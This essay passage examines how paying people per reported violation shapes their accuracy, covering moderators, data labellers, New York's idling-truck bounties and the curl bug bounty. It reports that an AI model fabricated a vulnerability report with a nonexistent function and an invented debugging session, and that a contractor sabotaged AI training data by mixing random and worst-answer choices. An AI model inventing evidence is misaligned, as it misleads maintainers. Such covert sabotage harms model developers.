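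A charge for failed cases does not help, because these cases succeed. Sarah Gardiner, lying ill in a ditch at Hammersmith, fit the words of the vagrancy statute. Likewise, if a site bans "graphic images of injury" and a doctor posts a photograph of a wound, a reviewer can flag it, and a checker who goes by the wording will uphold the flag.

Someone else could have the power to overlook such cases, as Landes and Posner suggest with judges and juries. The justices who refused rewards to vagrant-catchers had some of this power. The drawback is that an officer can also use it to favour his friends.

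### Paying a wage

A reviewer on a fixed wage gains nothing from wrong, staged or unfair flags, but the usual worry is that he also gains nothing from correct ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a fixed wage can still be the best arrangement, even when the employer can measure some of the work accurately.

They begin with one task. Under their assumptions, the best commission on a task that doesn't interact with any other is

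*B* / (1 + *r* × *C* × *σ*²)

where *B* is the value to the employer of a little more effort, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *C* is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measurement. If there is no luck, the worker should get the full value of her effort. The more her pay depends on luck, as it does when the site checks one flag in ten, the smaller the commission should be.

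With two tasks, the commission can fall to zero. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. Suppose the builder will do a certain amount of work for his basic fee and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and detail. Suppose also that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed will then lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the owner should offer none. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all.

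Upheld flags are easier to count than the rest of a reviewer's work, which includes reading the posts she leaves up, explaining her decisions, and noticing new kinds of fraud. If blatant spam takes two seconds to flag and a clever fraud takes ten minutes, and both pay 10 cents, she can make $3 a minute from spam or one cent a minute from fraud, so she will leave the frauds until the spam runs out.

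The result depends on strong assumptions. In the builder's case, time spent on one task is lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows a larger commission if the tasks help each other, for instance if a reviewer who finds a lot of spam also gets better at spotting fraud. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a commission and another does the rest for a wage. A site could pay per flag for spam and put its fraud team on salaries.

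American governments moved to salaries on a large scale. In the nineteenth century many prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction, and tax collectors took a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered. In *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*, a summary of his book, Parrillo (2014) calls such payments bounties, because officers earned them by doing things to people that those people didn't want. He contrasts them with fees for things people did want, such as citizenship. When clerks earned a fee for each new citizen, they approved applicants much more readily than the salaried officials who replaced them. A site that paid reviewers for each post they approved could presumably expect the same leniency.

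In Parrillo's account, bounties overcame part-time officers' reluctance to enforce unpopular tax and alcohol laws among their neighbours. London constables who feared a crowd were similarly reluctant. Bounties produced a great deal of enforcement, but they did not make people any more willing to obey, and may have made them less so. Parrillo thinks legislators switched to salaries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries mainly to make officers look disinterested, so that people would trust them.

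In a review that shares the book's title, *Against the Profit Motive*, Ariens (2014) puts more weight on corruption. He writes that bounty hunters applied the law "mercilessly and, in some cases, fraudulently", and that a major reason for the change was that it was hard to pay for enforcement without corruption. But if Parrillo is right, bounties would do damage even if every flag were correct. A user who learns that the reviewer was paid to remove her post has reason to doubt the decision, just as Old Bailey jurors doubted witnesses who stood to share a £40 reward.

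An employer who pays a wage needs some way to catch people who don't do the work. Becker and Stigler also considered paying workers more than they could get elsewhere, so that losing the job hurts, and then monitoring them. Suppose skimming the 10,000 posts takes four hours, ten fewer than reading them, and the reviewer values her time at $12 an hour. Skimming saves her $120. If an audit catches half of all skimmers, reading is the better choice only if the job is worth over $240 more to her than her next best option.

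Skimmers are hard to identify when violations are rare. Suppose the laziest possible reviewer flags nothing, and the site rereads a random 100 of the posts he left up. On average it will find one violation, but more than a third of the time it will find none and he will pass. The careful reviewer missed 20 violations among 9,821 posts, so there is an 18 per cent chance that a sample of 100 will include at least one of them and she will fail.

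### Seeded items

The site can tell careful reviewers from loose ones much better by mixing in posts whose answers it already knows, because it can then measure what a reviewer misses as well as what she flags. Suppose it adds 20 violations and 50 good posts to a batch of 10,000, and pays a bonus to anyone who catches at least 13 of the added violations and flags no more than three of the added good posts. The careful reviewer passes about 97 per cent of the time. The loose reviewer nearly always catches enough violations, but he flags about ten of the good posts and passes less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who flags nothing or everything always fails.

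Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study this kind of contract for people who label data for AI companies. ("Golden questions" are seeded items.) The company pays a base sum and adds a bonus if the labeller's answers pass a statistical test. More seeded items make the test better, but the benefit arrives slowly. With *n* items, the shortfall from an ideal world in which the company could see the labeller's effort directly shrinks in proportion to

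1 / √(*n* × log *n*)

so four times as many items reduce it by a little more than half. In ordinary statistical tests, errors disappear much faster than that. The difference is that a labeller can respond to the test. A company can easily tell hard work from random clicking, but a labeller who knows about the test has no need to click at random. She can slacken slightly, which is much harder to detect.

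Liu and colleagues conclude that seeded items should have nearly certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. These requirements conflict because posts with certain answers tend to be the easy ones, so a reviewer who handles them well may still be poor at borderline cases. If she can recognise the seeded items, she can be careful with those and skim everything else. Reviewers who talk to each other can also share a list of them, unless the site keeps making new ones. The site can also seed only the kinds of violations it already knows about.

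As long as the bonus depends only on the seeded items, though, staging a violation gains the reviewer nothing.

### Paying for a stated probability

A flag is a yes or a no, so it doesn't show how sure the reviewer was. The site could ask for a probability and pay according to how close it was to the truth, but it must use the right formula, or the reviewer will exaggerate how sure they are.

Suppose the site pays 10 cents multiplied by the probability the reviewer gave to the correct answer. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a post breaks the rules. If she reports 30 per cent, she earns 5.8 cents on average. If she reports 0 per cent, she earns 7 cents on average, because she gets the full 10 cents seven times in ten. She therefore earns more by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

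A proper scoring rule is a formula under which the honest probability earns the most on average. One common version, the quadratic rule, deducts the square of the error. Count a violation as 1 and a good post as 0, and let *x* be the true answer and *r* the probability she reports. The site pays

10 cents × [1 − (*x* − *r*)²].

If her real belief is *p*, the average deduction is (*r* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*). She can't change the second part, which comes from her uncertainty. The first part is zero only when she reports what she believes. With a belief of 30 per cent, she earns on average 7.9 cents by saying 30 per cent, 7 cents by saying 0 and 3 cents by saying 100.

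A reviewer can be honest without making any effort, however. If he opens nothing and says "1 per cent" for every post, he honestly reports what he knows and earns $990.10 for the batch. A reviewer who knew every answer for certain would earn $1,000. So the site pays almost all its money for the base rate, which it could have had for free.

The site can fix this by paying reviewers only for how much they improve on reporting "1 per cent" for every post. Suppose the careful reviewer reports 45 per cent for each post she would have flagged and 0.2 per cent for the rest, which is about how often she is right when she flags a post and wrong when she doesn't. She would earn $3.48. The loose reviewer, reporting his own true rates, would earn only 34 cents. This rule pays her about ten times as much as him, but the sums are so small that the site would have to raise them a lot to make 14 hours of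 reading worthwhile.

The rule still needs correct answers to compare with the reviewer's reports, for every post or at least a random sample. If the answers come from a biased checker, the reviewer will learn to predict the checker. The incentive to stage violations also returns, because reporting a planted one at 100 per cent earns her 9.8 cents more than the "1 per cent" baseline, almost the whole of the original reward.

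### Paying for agreement

Sometimes the correct answer is unavailable or costs too much to get. Peer prediction tries to work without it by comparing each reviewer's report with the reports of others. If two reviewers who cannot talk to each other both flag the same post, the most likely explanation is that they both saw something wrong with it.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe the main designs. The simplest pays two reviewers whenever their reports match. Suppose two careful reviewers read the same 10,000 posts, make their mistakes independently and each receive 10 cents per match. They agree on about 9,772 posts and earn $977.20 each. Two reviewers who call every post fine without opening any agree on all of them and earn $1,000 each. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)* gives an equivalent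 example for academic journals, where referees who reject every paper earn at least as much as honest ones.

Better designs pay only for surprising agreement. One subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer flags. Two people who never flag anything would agree by chance every time, so they earn nothing. The two careful reviewers agree on 97.7 per cent of posts, compared with 96.5 per cent expected by chance, and the difference earns each of them $12.36. Two loose reviewers would earn $11.14 each.

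Other researchers have aimed at the same result. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal (2016)* describes a pay rule under which reviewers could still settle on false answers but would earn less than by telling the truth. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review (2021)* sets out a scheme in which referees can expect to earn nothing if none of them makes an effort.

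Gao and colleagues think such schemes overlook what a reviewer can see without reading a post, such as its length. If half the posts are over fifty words and both reviewers flag exactly those, they always agree, though by chance they would agree only half the time. Under the improved rule they earn $500 each, forty times as much as the careful pair. A site might get suspicious if reviewers flagged half its posts, but they could instead pick a rarer feature, such as a particular emoji, that appears in about as many posts as the careful reviewer flags. They would still earn about $35 each, nearly three times what careful reviewers earn.

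Gao and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A scheme can't guarantee that honesty pays best if it uses only the reviewers' own reports and its designer doesn't know in advance what pattern honest reports would make. The site can't tell whether two reviewers agree because of what a post says or how it looks. Reviewers who never speak to each other might struggle to settle on the same emoji, but would find it easier to settle on length or bad spelling.

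Their own proposal is much simpler. Some of the time, a trusted person reviews the same item, and the reviewer's pay depends on whether her review matches. The rest of the time, she gets a flat sum. Since her pay never depends on her colleagues, she gains nothing by colluding with them. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted reviews than combining trusted reviews with any applicable peer-prediction scheme they know of.

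A rough example shows why, and where the argument could be challenged. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a reviewer values at $20, and being accurate earns her an extra $200 if a trusted person checks her batch. If her pay is otherwise flat, reading is worthwhile when the site checks more than 10 per cent of batches. Under the peer-prediction payments above, the site has to check about 19 per cent to make honest reading pay better than the emoji trick. But if each reviewer assumes that the others are honest, the $12.36 for agreement adds to her reasons to read, and checking about 4 per cent is enough. Peer prediction therefore saves money unless reviewers coordinate, in which case it wastes money.

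*Spot Check Equivalence (2024)* offers a scale for comparing such schemes. A scheme scores 1 if it does as well as checking every task against the truth, and 0 if it does no better than paying people at random. The scale is meant to show how much a site could save on experts by paying a larger number of ordinary reviewers to check each other.

Wright and colleagues tried flat pay with random checks in a large class where students marked each other's work. Gao and colleagues report that it worked well over three years. Teaching assistants supplied the trusted marks, and the proof assumes that such marks are right on average. If an assistant always marked long essays too generously, students would do best to mark them too generously as well.

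## Labellers and moderators paid by the piece

Companies that hire people to label data or moderate posts mostly pay by the hour or by the task rather than by a scoring formula, and many add targets for speed and accuracy. Published accounts of the industry don't describe any company that pays labellers or moderators for each violation they flag, but the industry is secretive, so one may exist. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 even to name the labelling services they used.

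### Hours, tasks and targets

Hourly pay is common for people who train AI models. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. They included red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The median rate for red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, so people whose job is to find faults can earn an hourly wage. The count leaves out roles with no stated hourly rate, so it doesn't measure how much work companies pay for by the task.

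Crowdwork platforms, which pass small tasks to a large pool of remote workers, usually pay by the task. Scale AI, one of the best-known labelling companies, told Silva's organisation that people on its Remotasks platform "are paid on a per-task basis", with safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Workers are usually paid only if the client approves the result, much as a justice could refuse a constable his ten shillings. But a labeller earns as much for marking a post harmless as for marking it harmful, so she has an incentive to give whichever answer takes her the least work and will still satisfy the client.

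Hourly pay can turn into pay by the task if the company limits the time. Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, sued the company in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, he alleged that Scale docked people's pay when a task ran longer than its own estimate. Gazetteer SF describes a similar allegation in another worker's suit. If a task has a ten-minute limit at $30 an hour, it pays at most $5, and someone who spends 20 minutes on a hard case earns $15 an hour. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that McKinney also complained of too little time to write safety data about subjects such as self-harm. Scale disputed his claims and settled for $12.5 million while denying liability, so no court decided whether they were true. (King & Siegel represents workers in cases of this kind.)

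Moderators more often have a base salary and a bonus. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed a TikTok moderator in Colombia who had to get through 900 videos a day. His base pay was 1.2 million pesos a month, and he could earn another 300,000 by meeting his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy, though he usually didn't. The bonus was at most a fifth of his total pay. But Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a report by the labour rights group Equidem, mentions a worker in Ghana whose bonus made up 72 per cent of his income.

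The nearest thing to a payment per flag is a charge that customers pay. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists a Scale plan that charged customers 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation. An image with ten marked objects would bring in 62 cents, and an image with one would bring in 8 cents. This pricing gives the labelling company a reason to mark more objects, whatever it pays its workers.

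### What a 95 per cent target rewards

Moderators in India had to be right at least 95 per cent of the time, according to *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025). A target like this often favours either flagging a post or leaving it up, even though it looks neutral.

When violations are as rare as in the earlier batch, which had 100 in 10,000 posts, an accuracy bonus in effect pays reviewers not to flag. If an auditor who knows all the right answers checks that batch, the careful reviewer scores 98.8 per cent, because she missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 99 good posts. Someone who flags nothing makes only 100 mistakes and scores 99 per cent. The loose reviewer, who found the most violations, scores about 80 per cent and loses his bonus.

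Most moderators see a different mix, because software or users have already picked out the posts that reach them. *Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) gives the usual workload in India as about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each. If 1,400 of those items are obvious and take 15 seconds each, and the other 100 are hard and take three minutes each, judging them all properly would take almost 11 hours. If 80 of the hard items are violations, the moderator can flag all 100 without studying them, make 20 mistakes and still score 98.7 per cent. If only 20 are violations, she can leave all 100 up and get the same score. The same contract will therefore lead her to over-flag hard cases when most are violations and to ignore them when few are.

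The site would notice the first habit if it measured precision, and the second if it measured recall separately for the hard items. To do the latter, it would have to know which items were hard, and it couldn't tell from the moderator's speed if she rushed them all.

The number of clicks an action takes also affects what moderators do. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee and her co-authors interviewed 16 moderators and watched some of them work by screen-share. On one Indian platform, removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it (making it less visible) took four. A moderator there skipped the posts that needed de-ranking, so impersonations stayed up until somebody else dealt with them. The University of Queensland's summary describes the opposite result on some platforms, where moderators removed posts because it was quicker. Both are plausible responses to the same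 quota. Sixteen interviews are enough to show that moderators do this, but not how often.

An accuracy score also depends on who decides the right answer. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a former moderator says that disagreeing with automated quality assessments could affect her bonus and shifts. In India, Chatterjee and colleagues watched a moderator delete every word the software had highlighted, without considering the context, because a supervisor had told her to leave none on the profile. If a moderator loses money whenever she disagrees with the software, she has little reason to use the judgment the company hired her for.

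### Experiments with bonuses

Much of this research began with Mason and Watts's *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds* (2009). They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks, and found that people did more work for higher pay but did not do it better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The form of payment made more difference than the amount, and paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

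Later results were mixed, until Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tried to explain why. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everybody was due 50 cents. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three bonus rules:

- no bonus
- an extra $1 for everyone
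- an extra $1 for anyone who found 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found.

The quality bonus led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, which raised recall by about six and a half percentage points. Giving everyone the extra dollar had the same effect, which appears to contradict Mason and Watts.

Ho and his colleagues think the explanation is fear of rejection. A client on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for bad work, which also lowers the worker's approval rating, so workers guess how good their work has to be. They have more to lose when the pay is higher. The researchers tested this by promising some workers the 50 cents if they found even one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Pay per accepted task is therefore a kind of performance pay, even when the client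 has announced no standard.

The size of the bonus and the type of task mattered too. An earlier experiment had offered 3 cents on top of 30 and found almost no effect, probably because 3 cents was too little to bother about. Across four tasks, bonuses helped only where people who spent longer also did better. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, report a similar result from a preliminary experiment on labelling emotions. One plain-English description of a bonus improved workers' performance on difficult items, but the wording made no difference on easy ones. A bonus might therefore persuade a moderator to read the whole conversation around a post, but it probably won't help her apply a rule that is too unclear to interpret.

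These findings are weaker evidence about flags than they seem, because Ho and his colleagues mainly measured how many real mistakes people found. A worker who also "corrected" a dozen good words would have scored just as well, so the result is evidence of recall but hardly any evidence of precision. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared unpaid volunteers with workers under several pay schemes on a difficult real task, and concluded that pay can be used to trade quality for speed.

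A more direct test would pay people under different schemes to find faults, then count their false alarms. *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022) proposes something close to this. People would review computer code for bugs in sessions of about 45 minutes, some for a flat €10 and others for pay that depended on their performance, including a reward for finding every bug. The paper describes the design but has no results.

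The 2015 result also predates chatbots. The obvious way to find more spelling mistakes then was to reread the article. A worker can now paste the article into a chatbot, so a bonus for quality may partly reward using a better chatbot.

### Answers pasted from AI

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often people use AI to answer paid surveys. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected people of using AI if they copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

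The researchers suspected 8 per cent of the people who took the basic five-minute survey on Prolific, a site popular with academics, and 83.7 per cent of those who took it on Mechanical Turk. Everyone on both sites had an approval rating above 98 per cent, so a long record of accepted work did not screen these people out. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

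The figures are for suspected use, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their survey also asked for written opinions, whereas a labeller who only ticks "breaks the rule" or "fine" has less text to paste from an AI tool. Each group had only about 50 people, so 8 per cent is four people.

To discourage AI use, the two researchers asked a separate Prolific group not to use it. They suspected nobody in that group, though a drop from four people to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled pasting. Suspected use fell to at least 27.5 per cent, though they detected it by a different method, and 29.4 per cent of the answers were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data. About one person in seven left no typing record and had perhaps switched off the recording.

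Speed was a poor clue. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet many researchers rely on it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those had seen answers they thought AI had written, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. Seventeen had rejected submissions and 13 had done nothing. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

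AI companies have the same problem with their own contractors. OpenAI employs thousands of people, through other firms, to rate and criticise its models' answers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that several had lost their jobs for giving the work to a chatbot. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught, but nobody gave a rate. Mercor, one of the hiring firms, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Mercor also advertises hourly rates, so piece pay is probably not the only cause. The contractor who admitted to Cox that they had used a chatbot blamed joyless work and the need for "a little boost".

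Other contractors check for AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. An internal document forbids them to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell suspected workers what raised suspicion. Keeping the signs secret makes them harder to evade, but it also means that an honest worker flagged for using dashes can't explain that they normally write that way.

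Pasted answers especially weaken checks that rely on agreement. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers were more alike than the others. If two labellers consult the same chatbot, they will often make the same mistake, and a site that pays for matching answers will pay them both.

### Careless, mistaken or gaming the rule

Suppose that three moderators, Ana, Ben and Carl, each had 50 flags overturned last month for different reasons. Ana clicks too fast. Ben reads every post, but he thinks a ban on "graphic images of injury" covers surgical photographs, and the person who checks his flags doesn't. Carl flags whatever the software highlights because that saves time.

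The site could put some of the same posts back in their queues a few weeks later. Ana would probably flag a different selection, since her mistakes are mostly random, whereas Ben would flag the surgical photographs again and could explain why. Carl would also flag the same posts again, but if the site highlighted different words, his flags would change to match. Even then, the site should ask who taught him to do this, because the Indian moderator who deleted every highlighted word was following instructions.

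Seeded items mostly catch people like Ana. For a labelling task about vaccination, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from cases on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), the job began with ten test items, and one in ten items after that was a test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 contributed and passed. But clear-cut tests like these leave out borderline posts.

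Honest people disagree about borderline cases even when no money depends on it. Xu and Malkin had two researchers independently judge how likely it was that AI had written each response. Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on how detailed a response was, which sounds easier to judge, was only 0.47. If a company had paid one of them for matching the other, she would have lost money on many responses she had read carefully.

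Clients tend to treat such disagreement as misconduct. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that people who commission labelling seldom mention the workers except to blame "bad actors" for spoiling the data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality, but still had to pay everyone, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Most of the 23 may well have been careless, but "they" can be ambiguous, and some may have read the sentences properly and disagreed.

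Some people give false answers on purpose for reasons other than money. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox of trying to sabotage the training by either choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. When one of two answers is clearly better, random picking is right about half the time and looks like carelessness. Someone who always picked the worse answer would be easy to catch, because they would be wrong far more often than chance. Mixing the two, as this contractor did, makes the sabotage much harder to distinguish from careless work.

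## Members of the public paid to report violations

Moderators review whatever their employer sends them. In some other schemes, any member of the public can look for violations and collect a reward for each good report, much as a private person could for bringing in a vagrant. New York City pays people who film idling trucks and buses, and many software projects pay people who find security flaws.

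### Idling trucks in New York

New York City drivers may not leave a parked vehicle's engine running for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school or park. McGill explains in *New York City residents get paid to report polluting commercial vehicles* (2025) that members of the public can report trucks and buses, but not cars, and collect a quarter of the fine. Fines run from $350 to $2,000, so a successful report earns between $87.50 and $500. Someone who made ten successful reports a week, all at the lowest fine, would earn $45,500 a year.

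The city requires much better evidence than a Georgian justice did. According to the NYC Department of Environmental Protection's official guide, *Citizens Air Complaint Program*, a reporter must upload a time-stamped video at least three minutes and four seconds long. It must show the number plate and the company's name, with either an audible engine or visible exhaust. At least two reviewers, including a supervisor, check it. If they approve, the department issues a summons and the case goes to a city tribunal. The reporter is paid only if the tribunal upholds the summons and the company pays. A reporter who lies commits a misdemeanour.

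Reports from the public rose as the police lost interest. The figures below for yearly complaints come from the NYC Mayor's Office (2023), and those for police tickets come from Streetsblog NYC (2023), a news site that campaigns for safer and cleaner streets.

| Year | Complaints from the public | Police tickets for idling |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,569 | 1,946 |
| 2021 | 12,267 | 323 |
| 2022 | 48,979 | 112 |

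Police officers wrote nearly 6,000 tickets in 2018. The public sent in 62,680 complaints from January to 21 May 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 162,000, almost eighteen times the 9,070 complaints sent in 2019.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, because it was already on offer in 2019 and 2020, when the numbers barely changed. Word may have spread slowly, and in October 2022 the city made reporting a little easier by accepting a ticked box in place of a sworn statement. But so many people would be very unlikely to stand beside a truck for three minutes with a phone without pay.

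People who report violations often wait a long time for their money. Streetsblog NYC (2026) puts the usual gap between a report and its hearing at the tribunal, OATH, at 15 months or more, and companies can lengthen it by not turning up. *Bus Companies and Other Commercial Vehicles Delay OATH Hearings for Idling Violations* (Reinvent Albany, 2026) found that one company had avoided paying at least $900,000 this way. So the people who check the reports are probably overloaded, but the companies cause some of the backlog.

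By March 2026 Amazon had paid $5,400 for 5,268 violations, on which it owed more than $9.8 million, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City* (2026). The reporters' share, a quarter of $5,400, is $1,350, or about 26 cents a violation. In May the city recovered more than $9 million from Amazon and its delivery contractors, so many reporters were presumably due some money.

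### Whether the reports are fair

The idling rule is much more exact than the vagrancy laws. A truck breaks it by idling for more than three minutes. Reporters can still catch trucks that are idling for a good reason. The city exempts trucks that are working a lift or keeping food cold, and a reporter who films a refrigerated truck has to show that its main engine was not running the refrigerator.

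After three appeal decisions in 2023, the department began to presume that a school bus idling beside a school within 15 minutes of the posted drop-off or pick-up time was doing so to keep its passengers comfortable. Reporters must now send the school's timetable with the video. A police officer might have ignored those buses from the start, but a reporter who ignores one gives up at least $87.50.

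The bus companies say that over-capture continues. The American Bus Association (2026) sued the city in federal court in May, arguing that the city penalises idling that operators may reasonably need to do. The association also complained that citations arrive months or years late, when companies can no longer investigate them, and that some operators have cut back their trips to New York. The city had partly addressed the lack of evidence in December 2024, when it began letting accused companies watch the videos online, as reported in Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024). However, a video doesn't help much if the company's defence depends on what the driver remembers.

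Staging a violation is harder here than it was with vagrants, since the reporter needs a real truck with its engine on. But a driver could leave the engine running while a friend filmed it, and the two could split the $87.50 reward. The company would pay the $350 fine, and the driver would lose nothing unless somebody noticed how often the same friend was there.

In theory, a company and a reporter could also both gain from a bribe. A company facing a $350 fine would save money by paying the reporter $150 to delete the video, and the reporter would get more than his share of the fine, 15 months sooner. English informers who collected half the fine could be bribed in the same way. But a company that can delay its fines for years has little reason to bribe anyone.

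A bill before the City Council would adjust the reward, set deadlines for reports and hearings, let companies correct some violations, and give reporters a code of conduct. *NYC Council Introduction 561* (intro.nyc, 2026) lists it as laid over in committee since its introduction in February. *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the Trucking Association of New York has also brought a lawsuit. *'Pay-to-Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (Meyer, 2026) describes an attempt to end the programme by a congressman who takes donations from bus companies. Both the programme's opponents and the people who defend it by sending in videos have money at stake.

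### The curl bounty

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all carry copies of it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion (Stenberg, in *The pressure*). In April 2019 the project began to pay for reports of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, as opposed to ordinary bugs. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money for many years.

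Stenberg (2024) reports in *curl bug-bounty stats* that the curl project paid about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024 the project had received 477 reports and paid out $84,260, or about $177 per report. It had confirmed 15.4 per cent of the reports as vulnerabilities. Another 65.3 per cent were not even bugs, which Stenberg attributed partly to "luck-seekers" hoping for easy money. The remaining fifth or so must have been ordinary bugs.

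In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5 per cent, so the team had to read at least twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven. Seven experienced maintainers read the reports. By September they were getting three or four a week, and a single report could take several of them hours or days, as Stenberg describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

Many of the new reports came from AI models. Stenberg (2026) debunks one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function named as the cause did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the debugging session and memory contents offered as proof. If the sender knew this, the report was plainly a staged capture. But Stenberg thinks AI also misled some reporters who meant no harm.

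At the average award of $1,220, a report with a 5 per cent chance of success was worth $61, which is poor pay for a day's careful work but very good for a few minutes with a chatbot. The reporter risked a ban and some public ridicule, but no money. People often suggested that the project charge a small entry fee, but Stenberg decided against it because handling payments and refunds across borders takes work and a fee would also deter people with real findings.

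The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Money alone doesn't explain why curl fared so badly. HackerOne, which ran the bounty's website, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that the money was a big part of the reason, but he says he doesn't know why curl fared worse than the others.

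### What happened when the money stopped

At first, reports fell to almost none. But the project had also moved its reporting page from HackerOne to GitHub on the same day, so some people may not have found the new address. On 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

Then the reports returned in greater numbers than ever. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, written in April 2026, put the recent rate at about double that of 2025, and in one week in October the project received about ten a day (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Ending the reward did not protect the checkers for long. Once AI had made flaws easy to find, plenty of people were willing to report them without pay, perhaps for the credit or to advertise a tool.

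The reports were also much better. The share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15 or 16 per cent by April. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although AI was involved in all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in recent months.

Ending the bounty may have driven off the luck-seekers, or the AI models may have improved. Both happened within a few months, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right. People from 27 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, in what he calls an unscientific poll. That points to better models, since curl's decision could hardly have improved the reports sent to the Linux kernel.

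At Google, by contrast, better models had not got rid of bad reports where money was still on offer. The company was still paying its bounty for open-source software in September 2026, when the same models were available to everyone. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

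The contrast may come partly from different definitions of an invalid report. If 15 or 16 per cent of curl's reports are vulnerabilities, about five in six are not, and a strict bounty programme could count all of those as invalid, even though they are the reports that improved at curl.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024, paid | 15% | 19% | 65% |
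| 2026 before November, mostly unpaid | About 15% | About 43% | About 40% |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is a rough estimate, because it combines the April figure for vulnerabilities with an average for bugs over most of the year. But it suggests that even in 2026 a large minority of reports identified no fault.

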